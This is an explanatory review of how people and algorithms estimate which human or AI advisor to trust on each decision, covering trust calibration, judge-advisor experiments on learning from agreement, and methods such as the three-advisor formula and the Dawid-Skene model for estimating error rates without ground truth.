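# Estimating which advisor to trust on each decision in human-AI and multi-agent teams

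## The problem of choosing whom to believe on each decision

People often have to act on advice from sources that disagree. A doctor's reading of a scan may differ from an AI model's, and a customer-service program may get three different answers to the same question from three language models. A person or program then has to choose which answer to follow, usually before anyone knows which is right. Several fields study this problem. Human-factors researchers came to it through work on pilots and autopilots, and computer scientists partly through work on "routers", programs that pick one of several AI models for each question.

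An advisor is any person or AI model whose answer is available before the decision. An opinion is one advisor's answer on one decision. The team's final decision is separate from the opinions and may match all, some or none of them. The person who makes the final decision can also be an advisor. For example, a doctor is an advisor if she reads the scan before looking at the AI's answer.

### Ten cases

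Suppose a clinician and an AI model judge the same ten cases. The AI is right on seven, the clinician on six, and both are right on five. So only the AI is right on two cases, only the clinician is right on one, and both are wrong on two. Always following the AI gives seven correct answers, while choosing the right advisor each time gives eight.

Seven in ten and six in ten measure overall reliability, the share of all decisions on which an advisor is right. Overall reliability can sensibly guide the choice of which advisor to keep if there is money for only one, but it is a poor guide to a single case where the clinician is right and the AI is wrong. For that case, the decider needs decision-level reliability, the probability that an advisor is right on this particular decision, given what is known about it.

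Choosing between the advisors can't help on the two cases where both are wrong. If the questions are yes-or-no, these cases are hard to spot because the advisors give the same wrong answer and appear to confirm each other. They agree on seven cases and are right on five of those, or 71%, which is hardly better than the AI's 70% overall. Choosing well can only matter on the three cases where they disagree.

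Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, made the same count on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. They took the most common answer among three human raters as the human answer and used Anthropic's model Sonnet for the AI answer. An overlapping team, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), had earlier compared human majority answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 952 questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The proportions are not far from the invented ones.

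| | Ten-case example | Shi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5 | 49.8% | 41.0% |
| Only the AI right | 2 | 15.5% | 27.9% |
| Only the human side right | 1 | 12.7% | 8.9% |
| Neither right | 2 | 22.0% | 22.2% |
| Always following the AI | 7 | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| Right choice every time | 8 | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Choosing between two advisors on each case can raise accuracy above that of the better advisor by at most the share of cases in which only the weaker advisor is right. For this purpose, the weaker advisor is therefore worth consulting if and only if it is right in cases where the stronger one is wrong.

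That gain has been hard to achieve. Xu and colleagues chose between the human and AI answers by comparing confidence scores and reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence signal and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they reported the selection rule that did best on the test questions themselves, which is a generous way to score, but the average result was still 0.3 points below always using the better source.

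The possible gain is larger still when the advisors are a pool of language models. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that, across five benchmarks, picking a correct model on every question would beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points. On another benchmark, according to figures in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model scored 68.01, the best router 71.94, and a perfect choice on every question 91.64. Picking the best model for each data set with hindsight gave only 73.10. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from differences between individual questions, which a rule like "use this model for mathematics" cannot capture.

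Some of the apparent gain from choosing the right advisor on each decision may be unattainable. If two advisors answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each is right half the time, but at least one is right on 75% of questions. Choosing between them in hindsight would raise accuracy by 25 points, but no method could achieve any of that gain in advance. *The Routing Plateau* partially tested for this effect by drawing ten answers from each of nine models on 5,000 questions and using the majority of each model's ten answers to decide whether it counted as right. The share of questions that at least one model got right stayed close to its earlier value of 82.7%, compared with 68.4% accuracy for the best router. This rules out luck in a single draw as the main explanation for the gap, but a model could still make the same guess consistently and happen to be correct.

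How much a decider can realistically gain depends on the context, meaning the known features of a decision that help to predict who is right. Suppose that three quarters of scans are sharp and the rest blurred, that the AI is right on 80% of the sharp ones and 40% of the blurred ones, and that the clinician is right on 60% of both. Overall, the AI is right on 70% of scans and the clinician on 60%, as in the ten cases. A decider who follows the AI on sharp scans and the clinician on blurred ones is right on 75%, halfway between the 70% from always following the AI and the 80% possible with hindsight. Without a record of image quality, the decider would have no reason to depart from the AI.

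### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

In *Trust in automation*, a review that shaped much of the later research, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the observed behaviour of following advice. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because an operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on or may decide that the benefit is not worth the effort.

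People's stated trust in an advisor can differ from how much they rely on it. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed little trust in AI systems, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily. They expressed more trust in human experts but relied on them less.

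Most studies of advice therefore measure reliance, because it is observable, directly changes the decision, and can also be measured in a program, which has no feelings to survey. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a trust indicator, a signal given before the decision that indicates whether to follow an opinion. The paper uses reliance as a stand-in for trust because nobody has a definite measure of trust as an inner state. This substitution is reasonable as long as nobody reads the results as evidence of what people feel or that the advisor deserved to be followed.

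Trust calibration means matching reliance on an advisor to how likely the advisor is to be right. People can rely on an advisor too much or too little. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation.

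The same group of people can make both errors, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, most of them with advice from the language model GPT-4. Some radiologists saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the model's first choice was wrong, their final answer still matched it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. When the first choice was right, their answer matched it in 75% to 88% of cases.

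However, when a doctor's diagnosis matches an AI's wrong suggestion, this is only weak evidence that the doctor followed it, since doctors can make the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides an estimate of how often this happens. The system generated suggestions in every simulated consultation but displayed them in only some. When a suggestion was wrong, the physician's leading diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was displayed and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Going by these figures, about seven in ten of the matches with displayed suggestions would have happened anyway. The study had only 13 physicians, and the difference could be due to chance.

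The usual remedy is to record the person's own answer before showing the advice, then let them revise it. This lets researchers distinguish a person who changed a wrong answer to match good advice from one who had the right answer all along. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts reliance only on the cases where person and AI disagree. In the ten-case example, with yes-or-no questions, they disagree on three cases, and the ideal is to follow the AI on the two where it is right. A clinician who follows it on two of the three can still do badly. If she follows the AI on the one case where she was right, and on only one of the two where it was right, she gets six of the ten answers correct. She would have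 got seven by always following the AI.

Guo and colleagues call this kind of shortfall discrimination loss and separate it from the loss that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this caused little loss, and following it on the wrong questions caused far more. The main calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker with hindsight, which inflates the discrimination loss, although a coarser calculation supported the same conclusions. If they are right, telling the participants to trust the AI a bit less would have achieved little, because they needed help recognising which questions to follow it on.

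### Evidence about an advisor

Nobody can directly observe how reliable an advisor is on a particular decision, so the decider has to estimate it. The estimate can draw on five sources of evidence, which differ mainly in how much ground truth they require.

Past outcomes are the most direct evidence of whom to believe. Outcome feedback is information about whether an answer was right, received after the decision. With enough of it, a person or an algorithm can learn who tends to be right in which context. Designers of such algorithms often score them by regret, the reward lost compared with a benchmark such as always following the best advisor. Feedback may come late or never, though. Henrique and Santos assume that it arrives immediately and accurately, but acknowledge that this doesn't hold in many real settings. Feedback can also be partial when there are more than two possible answers,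 since learning that one of ten possible diagnoses was wrong leaves nine.

Even without knowing the correct answers, a team can measure how often each advisor agrees with the others. An advisor who usually agrees with the rest is probably right more often than one who seldom does, provided that the advisors do not make the same mistakes.

A decider can score advisors on test questions with known answers before relying on anyone's advice. The scores are informative to the extent that the questions resemble the real decisions.

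Spot checks compare a small share of live decisions with the truth. They avoid the mismatch between test and practice, but each check requires money or expert time, so there may be few for any one advisor and even fewer for any one kind of case.

The last source is the advisor's own stated confidence, which is useful because it varies from one decision to the next, but it only partly separates right answers from wrong ones. Shi and colleagues found that, when one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet had stated more confidence in the right one about 73% of the time and Google's Gemini 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who Should I Trust* that people's confidence in themselves is often a poor guide too. They add that one advisor's confidence is never enough by itself. For example, a person with a 50% chance of being right does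 better to follow an AI with a 55% chance.

### The reference answer

When the truth is unknown, a method that scores opinions must compare them with some other reference answer, such as a majority vote among the advisors or an algorithm's estimate of the best answer.

Suppose three models classify a lesion as benign and two classify it as malignant. The majority vote is "benign", so the other two look wrong. An algorithm that has learned from past outcomes that those two are usually right about lesions of this sort may answer "malignant" from the same five opinions, and then the three look wrong. When there are only two advisors and they disagree, as with the clinician and the AI, there is no majority.

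Henrique and Santos use the second kind of reference. Their algorithm estimates the best answer from the context and the opinions together, and the indicator marks whether each opinion matches that estimate. The estimate can differ from every opinion, so it could be right in the two cases in ten where the clinician and the AI are both wrong. It can also differ from both in the five cases where they are right. How often each happens depends on the outcomes the algorithm has learned from.

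## How people judge advisors when nobody tells them the answer

People judge their advisors even when they never find out who was right. A patient who sees two doctors about the same back pain often ends up trusting one more than the other without learning which diagnosis was correct. Psychologists study such judgments with a set-up called a judge-advisor system, in which people answer a question, hear advice, and can then revise their answer.

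Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people can learn which advisors are reliable without outcome feedback. In the first of three experiments, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which box held more. They marked their answer on a scale from completely sure of the left box to completely sure of the right. One of four virtual advisors, each with a photograph and a voice, then gave an opinion, and the participant could revise both answer and confidence. The program adjusted the difficulty so that each participant's first answers were right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest heard no tone. Everyone saw an overall score after each block of 50 questions, but that score couldn't favour any one advisor because all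 four appeared equally often.

Two of the advisors were right on 80% of questions and two on 60%. Each pair contained one advisor who was always right when they claimed to be sure and one whose confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. All four sounded sure equally often, so participants couldn't do well just by trusting the most confident advisor.

Pescetelli and Yeung compared three rules that people might use to judge advisors. People who get feedback can count how often each advisor is right. Without feedback, they can count how often the advisor agrees with their own first answer. A more refined rule, called the agreement-in-confidence heuristic, gives more weight to questions on which they felt sure. If you are certain that the left of two boxes had more dots, an advisor who picks the other box must be wrong, and you have reason to trust that advisor less in future. If you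 were guessing, you learn little about the advisor from the same disagreement.

### What agreement can reveal

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the person is right with probability *a* and the advisor with probability *b*, and that they err independently. They agree when both are right, which has probability *ab*, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). So:

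agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With *a* = 0.707 and *b* = 0.80, this comes to 0.566 + 0.059, or about 0.62. For an advisor who is right 60% of the time it is about 0.54. Anyone who reads the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy will therefore underrate both advisors, and will see a gap of 8 points where the real gap is 20. The order is still correct, though, and a person who knows their own accuracy can undo the distortion by solving for *b*:

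*b* = (agreement rate − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1)

For the better advisor this gives (0.624 − 0.293) / 0.414, which is 0.80 again.

The correction depends on knowing *a*. A participant who is right 71% of the time but believes they are right 90% of the time would estimate the same advisor's accuracy at about 66%, so people who overrate themselves underrate good advisors. Agreement also becomes less informative as *a* falls towards one half. Someone who answers by tossing a coin agrees with every advisor half the time, so they learn nothing about any of them. If *a* is below one half, the participant will rank the advisors in reverse order.

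Chance also affects these judgments. Participants met each advisor 100 times, and even a participant who remembered every agreement would see the 60% advisor agree more often than the 80% advisor about one time in ten.

Weighting by confidence helps because agreement is more informative on questions the participant is more likely to get right. For example, a participant might be right on 90% of the questions she feels sure about and 50% of those she guesses, with equal numbers of each. On the guesses, she agrees with every advisor half the time. On the sure questions, she agrees 74% of the time with an advisor who is right 80% of the time, and 58% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time. If she counts all questions equally, that 16-point gap shrinks to 8. She can tell the advisors apart more easily by concentrating on the questions she felt sure about, as long as she is in fact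 right more often when she feels sure.

### What participants learned from agreement

In Experiment 1, people rated the accurate advisors as more competent than the inaccurate ones and changed their confidence more in response to the accurate advisors' advice. These effects did not differ detectably in size between people who got feedback and people who did not. Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people can learn who is reliable without feedback.

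The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Among the 23 people without feedback, accuracy clearly affected how far they followed the advice, but its effect on the ratings fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Finding no difference between two groups of 23 is also weak evidence that both learned equally well.

Experiment 1 could not show which rule people were using, because an accurate advisor who errs independently will do well under all three. For Experiment 2, with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung therefore broke the link between agreement and accuracy. They set how often each advisor agreed with the participant separately for questions the participant got right and questions the participant got wrong. Since participants were right about seven times in ten, the expected counts per ten questions were:

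| Advisor | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Advisor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 | 2.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

The participant gets three questions in ten wrong, and the inaccurate advisor who often agrees gives the same wrong answer on 2.5 of those three. These correlated errors inflate agreement. If two people with accuracies *a* and *b* are both right on a share *ab* + *c* of questions, where *c* is the excess over what independence would give, they agree 2*c* more often than they would if their answers were independent. For this advisor *c* is 0.13, which raises agreement from 54% to 80%.

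Someone who is right 70% of the time can expect to agree with an independent advisor on at most 70% of questions, and only if the advisor is always right. For an advisor who agrees 80% of the time, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 125%. A careful participant could therefore have recognized agreement well above their own accuracy as a sign of shared mistakes. That agreement still wouldn't show how good the advisor was, since the accurate and inaccurate advisors who often agreed both reached 80%.

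Participants without feedback treated agreement as a sign of competence. It accounted for about 18% of the variation in their competence ratings, while accuracy had no detectable effect. Participants with feedback rated the advisors mostly by accuracy, but they also rated agreeing advisors somewhat higher, even though they should have been able to see from the feedback that those advisors were no better.

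The advisors' accuracy did have a small effect on how much people without feedback followed their advice (p = 0.05). Confidence weighting could explain this. If two advisors agree with a participant equally often, the more accurate one agrees more often when the participant is right, and people tend to feel more confident when they are right.

Experiment 3 tested confidence weighting more directly, with 48 participants. Its three advisors were all right 70% of the time and all agreed with the participant 58% of the time, so counting correct answers or agreements would not distinguish them. They differed only on questions the participant got right. One advisor agreed on 80% of these when the participant was highly confident and 60% when confidence was low, another did the reverse, and the third agreed on 70% regardless of confidence.

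Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the advisor who agreed with their confident answers, as the heuristic predicts. They rated this advisor significantly higher than the steady advisor, but not significantly higher than the advisor who agreed with their unsure answers (p = 0.07, one-sided). The heuristic also predicts that the advisor who agreed with their unsure answers would be rated lowest. The steady advisor was rated lowest instead, though not by a reliable margin. The experiment therefore supports some role for confidence but doesn't show that people follow the heuristic closely.

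With feedback, the order partly reversed, and people gave the highest ratings to the advisor who agreed with their unsure answers. All three advisors had the same overall reliability, but this one was right more often when the participant was right but unsure. Participants with feedback seem to have noticed this difference in decision-level reliability, which participants without feedback got backwards.

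Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated larger groups whose members learn whom to trust from confidence-weighted agreement. When members erred independently, they came to trust skilled members more, although those who were poor at the task themselves distinguished less sharply between good and bad advisors, as the formula predicts. When some members shared a bias and nobody received feedback, the biased members came to trust each other more than they trusted the rest of the group.

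### Agreement with an AI model

The advisors in these experiments had human faces and voices, and people might judge a machine differently. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested this in three experiments. Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, first alone and then with a machine-learning model's prediction. Henrique and Santos later reused the data to test their trust indicator.

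Lu and Yin knew from a pilot study which answer most people would give to each question and how confident they would be. For the first 20 questions of Experiment 1, they chose ones on which people were confident and at least 80% gave the same answer. They set the model's predictions by hand to match the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions, depending on the version, and kept the model right on 70% in every version. The 301 participants received no feedback. They then answered ten questions on which people tend to be unsure, where every version of the model made the same predictions.

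People who had seen more agreement relied on the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The 100% group's final answers matched the model's more often than the 40% group's did, by about a third of a standard deviation. After first disagreeing with the model, the 100% group switched to its answer more often, by about half a standard deviation. People who had seen more agreement also thought the model had been more accurate.

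This result is more troubling because people relied least on the model that could add most to the majority's answers. The majority was right on 14 of the first 20 questions. The 100% model matched the majority every time, so it made the same six mistakes. The 40% model was right on those six questions and wrong on six others that the majority got right, so on every question at least one of the two was right. To benefit from the 40% model, though, people would still have had to work out when to follow it.

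In Experiment 2, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants how accurate the model had been on the first 20 questions, but gave no feedback on individual questions. The accuracy was either 50% or 80%, and the model had matched the majority on either 50% or 80% of the questions. Once people knew the accuracy, they relied more on the more accurate model, and the level of agreement no longer had a detectable effect overall.

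There was also weak evidence that, when the model was 80% accurate, people who had agreed with it less relied on it more. Lu and Yin suggest that these people may have begun to doubt themselves. That would make sense, because people can also use the agreement formula to estimate their own accuracy from the model's. If the errors are independent, someone who knows that a model is right 80% of the time and has agreed with it on only half of the questions should conclude that they were guessing.

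In Experiment 3, Lu and Yin tested whether people's confidence when they agree or disagree with the model affects how much they rely on it. Confident agreement did not consistently raise reliance, and confident disagreement lowered it only among people who had also felt sure when they agreed with the model. People who had mostly agreed with the model while unsure did not react to confident disagreement, perhaps because they also thought their own accuracy was low. This experiment is the weakest of the three because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model. Lu and Yin therefore analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with it on at most eight of the twelve questions, but selecting people by something that happened during the experiment can itself create differences between groups.

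### A weaker effect with criminal-justice predictions

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test that found a much smaller effect. The researchers asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. They had trained two models of nearly equal accuracy that disagreed on some defendants. For ten hard cases, they chose which model's prediction to show so that it matched the participant's own in nine, five or one of the cases. This let them vary agreement while still showing genuine predictions.

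The level of earlier agreement did not affect how often people's answers matched the model's on the next 15 cases. Without feedback, people who had seen five matches switched to the model's answer 9 percentage points more often than those who had seen one, but this difference was only marginally significant, and nine matches brought no further rise. Agreement increased people's confidence in their own predictions, but only without feedback. Outcome feedback lowered reliance on the model. In the group with the least agreement, for example, the share of answers matching the model's fell from 76% to 66%.

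Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may not give algorithms the trust they give like-minded humans. They also suggest that people who saw nine matches found the model redundant, while those who saw one match thought it was error-prone.

Another explanation is that Lu and Yin varied agreement on questions where people felt sure, whereas Fogliato and colleagues varied it on hard cases, where participants were right only 45% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula makes agreement almost uninformative, because a participant would agree with an independent advisor who is right 80% of the time on 47% of cases, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 49%. People who gave little weight to agreement on such cases were right to do so. But if people weight agreement by how sure they feel, this explanation is incomplete, because participants reported being nearly as confident on the hard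 cases as on the easy ones (3.5 against 3.9 on a five-point scale). Participants may also have learned less from agreement because they had read at the outset that the model was well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often rearrests occurred.

### Conversations with language models

Today's AI advisors can argue for their answers, which might help people spot a bad advisor. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Students answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On the first four, a helpful version of the model always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful version always argued for the wrong one. On the fifth, both versions argued against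 the student's answer.

The clearest results come from the third of their four experiments, which assigned students at random to receive feedback or not. On the fifth question, these shares of students gave up their own answer for the model's:

| | Helpful on the first four | Unhelpful on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, the model's record made a large difference to whether students adopted its answer. Without feedback, students adopted the unhelpful model's answer more often, but the bottom row covers about a hundred students, so the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment without feedback used a fifth question on which students felt unsure, and 90% of them adopted the model's answer after helpful advice, compared with 89% after unhelpful advice.

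These percentages measure how much an advisor's record affects the next decision, not how well people chose. In the third experiment, the fifth question was always one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, so everyone who followed the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. That includes the 67% who followed the helpful model, even though they had good reason to trust it.

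The results without feedback do not contradict Pescetelli and Yeung, because students in this experiment could not use agreement to tell the helpful model from the unhelpful one. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The helpful model agreed with the student on the two correct answers, and the unhelpful model agreed on the two incorrect ones. Both models therefore agreed with the student on half of the questions, and the student felt about equally sure of all four answers. This is the case *a* = 0.5 in the formula, where agreement provides no information about the advisor. Confidence would have been a poor guide on the full set of 30 questions too, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

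In the experiment, the conversations did not make up for the missing cue. When the model disagreed with students who received no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 48% of the time if it was arguing for the wrong one, over the first four questions. Yet those who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. The students had only four short conversations, compared with 100 encounters with each advisor in the dot-counting task, so people might learn more over months of use.

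The students trusted the model from the first question. In the fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisors, people who disagreed with their advisor on that question adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's answer 50% of the time. Trust in the model started so high that it had little room to rise, and in these experiments feedback mostly lowered it when the model had been wrong.

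### Agreement inside one AI system

People respond to agreement between an advisor's sources as well as to agreement with their own opinions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers had queried the model three times about each car: once with the photographs, once with the written specifications, and once with both. Everyone saw the combined opinion, and half also saw the two partial ones. The researchers chose cars for which the combined opinion was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial opinions agreed, so agreement gave no indication of whether to follow the advice.

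People treated agreement among the partial opinions as informative anyway. When the partial opinions about a car agreed, showing them led people to follow correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the partial opinions disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

The display still improved decisions by 3.8 percentage points on the cars where the partial opinions agreed. People followed the advice more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, but it was right three times out of four, so the gain outweighed the loss. Measuring only the accuracy of the final decisions would have shown a success without revealing that people had become worse at catching errors.

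The participants' response to agreement was understandable. They had no feedback to show them that agreement was uninformative in this task, and outside the laboratory, two sources are often more likely to be right when they agree. But both partial opinions came from the same model, so the same mistaken assumptions could have affected the one based on photographs and the one based on specifications. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the opinions as independent confirmation, though their experiment can't rule out other reasons for the effect.

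### What the mixed results support

There is fairly good evidence that people use agreement to judge advisors. Agreement affected how much people relied on advisors in the dot-counting, speed-dating and used-car experiments, and the study that found little effect had varied agreement on questions where it was of little use. The evidence is weaker that people weight agreement by their own confidence. It comes largely from the 23 people without feedback in Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment, and Lu and Yin's results were more complicated when they tried to vary confidence directly.

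There is little sign that people check whether an advisor's agreement with them indicates accuracy. They seem to use agreement in much the same way when the advisor errs independently, when the advisor shares their mistakes, and when a researcher has made agreement uninformative. How well they judge an advisor therefore depends on how informative agreement happens to be. This is a particular worry with language models, because people often consult them about things they don't know, and their own answers are then a poor standard for judging the advice.

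Telling people an advisor's overall reliability is a promising remedy, since it displaced the effect of agreement in Lu and Yin's second experiment, but somebody has to know the figure. The agreement formula requires only the person's own accuracy, which a short test could supply. Its weakness is that it assumes the person and the advisor make errors independently. With one advisor, there is one agreement rate but two unknowns, the advisor's accuracy and the extent of shared mistakes, so more agreement data cannot distinguish a good advisor from a like-minded one. Three or more advisors provide more agreement rates to compare, which makes it possible to estimate everyone's accuracy without knowing any of the answers, if their errors are independent enough.

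## Estimating error rates from agreement alone

Three advisors form three pairs, so comparing their answers gives three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies. If the advisors err independently, those rates are enough to work out each advisor's accuracy.

### Three advisors

For yes-or-no questions, the algebra is simplest on a scale where tossing a coin scores 0 and always being right scores 1:

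*x* = 2 × accuracy − 1

*s* = 2 × agreement rate − 1

On this scale, the agreement formula for two independent advisors, *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), becomes a product. For advisors 1 and 2:

*s*₁₂ = *x*₁*x*₂

Likewise, *s*₁₃ = *x*₁*x*₃ and *s*₂₃ = *x*₂*x*₃. Multiplying *s*₁₂ by *s*₁₃ gives *x*₁²*x*₂*x*₃, and dividing by *s*₂₃ leaves only *x*₁². So:

*x*₁ = √(*s*₁₂*s*₁₃ / *s*₂₃)

Suppose the advisors are right on 90%, 80% and 60% of questions. Advisors 1 and 2 then agree on 74% of questions, advisors 1 and 3 on 58%, and advisors 2 and 3 on 56%. Someone who knows only these agreement rates can compute √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8 for advisor 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation for the other two advisors gives 80% and 60%.

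The formula assumes that advisors make errors independently and that each advisor is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Suppose one scan in ten shows a tumour and three advisors always answer "no tumour". Because they never disagree, the formula gives each of them an accuracy of 100%, although they are right on only 90% of scans and miss every tumour.

The advisors must also be better than chance on the whole. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 60%, because swapping every advisor's right and wrong answers doesn't change how often they agree. Taking the positive square root means assuming that these advisors are usually right, which can't be tested from the agreement rates.

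Even when all this holds, the formula needs many questions if one advisor is weak. Over 100 questions, advisors 2 and 3 could easily agree on 51% or 61% instead of the expected 56%. With the other two rates unchanged, 61% would lower the estimate for advisor 1 to 80%, and 51% would raise it to an impossible 148%. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses the same square-root formula to combine error-prone sources of training labels and proves an upper bound on the expected error. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, but halving the weakest source's *x* makes it 32 times larger.

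*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) argues that errors that are independent in the long run may still be correlated on a particular test. An advisor's score on a finite test is always a ratio of whole numbers, but the formula can return an irrational square root. When it does, the errors on that test cannot have been exactly independent. The paper's experiments never produced a test with exactly independent errors. This matters most for short tests, since chance correlations shrink as the number of questions grows.

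### When two advisors share errors

Correlated errors are a more serious problem because adding more questions does not remove them. Suppose the three accuracies stay the same, but advisors 2 and 3 now err together more often, so that they are both wrong on 12.5% of questions instead of 8% and agree on 65% instead of 56%. Advisor 1 still errs independently of both.

| | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 | Advisor 3 |
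|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Estimate if all errors are independent | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Estimate if advisors 2 and 3 share errors | 75% | 97% | 66% |

The formula treats the extra agreement between advisors 2 and 3 as skill. Advisor 1, the best of the three, then appears to disagree too often with two good advisors and falls to second place. This mistake is undetectable from the agreement rates, because the wrong estimates are plausible percentages and reproduce all three rates exactly.

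A fourth advisor lets us check for such errors. If all four err independently, *s*₁₂*s*₃₄, *s*₁₃*s*₂₄ and *s*₁₄*s*₂₃ must be equal, since each is the product of all four *x* values. If advisor 4 is right 70% of the time and errs independently, the first two products are each 0.038, but the shared errors raise *s*₁₄*s*₂₃ to 0.096. This mismatch shows that the four advisors' errors aren't all independent, but not whether the related pair is 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

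The check doesn't work if the advisors' errors come from a shared source, because agreement data alone can't distinguish the truth from another source that everybody follows. If all the advisors rely on a textbook that is right on 80% of questions, and each departs from it at random, the products will still match, but the formula will measure how often each advisor agrees with the textbook. An advisor who agrees with it 90% of the time will have an estimated accuracy of 90% but a true accuracy of 74%.

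### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for medical records, which often contain errors. Their model allows for more than two possible answers and for advisors who recognise some answers better than others.

Their original data, which *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) reanalyses, came from five anaesthetists who read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart, so there were seven ratings per patient and 315 in all.

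The model estimates a confusion matrix for each advisor, a table of how often the advisor gives each answer for each true category. For example, one row might show that an anaesthetist puts 70% of true category-2 patients in category 2, 20% in category 1 and 10% in category 3. The model also estimates how common each category is.

If the true categories were known, anyone could fill in the confusion matrices by counting. If the confusion matrices were known, anyone could work out the likely category of each patient. Since neither is known, the algorithm alternates between the two:

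1. It starts from the votes. For each patient, the share of ratings in each category serves as the provisional probability of that category, which is a softer version of a majority vote.
2. It estimates the error rates from those probabilities. A patient with five of seven ratings in category 2 counts as five sevenths of a category-2 patient when the algorithm fills in the confusion matrices.
3. It re-estimates each patient's category from the new error rates.
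4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If advisor *i* gave the rating *r*ᵢ, then:

P(true category is *k*) ∝ *p*ₖ × P₁(*r*₁ | *k*) × P₂(*r*₂ | *k*) × …

Here *p*ₖ is the share of patients in category *k*, and each other term comes from one advisor's confusion matrix. The algorithm rescales the results to sum to 1. Multiplying the terms is correct only if the advisors' errors are independent given the true category.

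This alternation is an example of expectation-maximization (EM), which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". The starting point matters because, as with the three-advisor formula, swapping the category labels gives an equally good fit. Starting from the votes usually leads to the solution in which the majority is mostly right.

The anaesthetists' data illustrate how the method works but can't test it, since nobody knew the patients' true categories. The sample is also small for such a flexible model. Each confusion matrix has 12 free entries, so the model must estimate 60 error rates and three category frequencies from 315 ratings. One doctor's three readings of the same form are probably not independent, but the model treats them as if they were, which gives that doctor's habits extra weight.

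### What the model adds on a single decision

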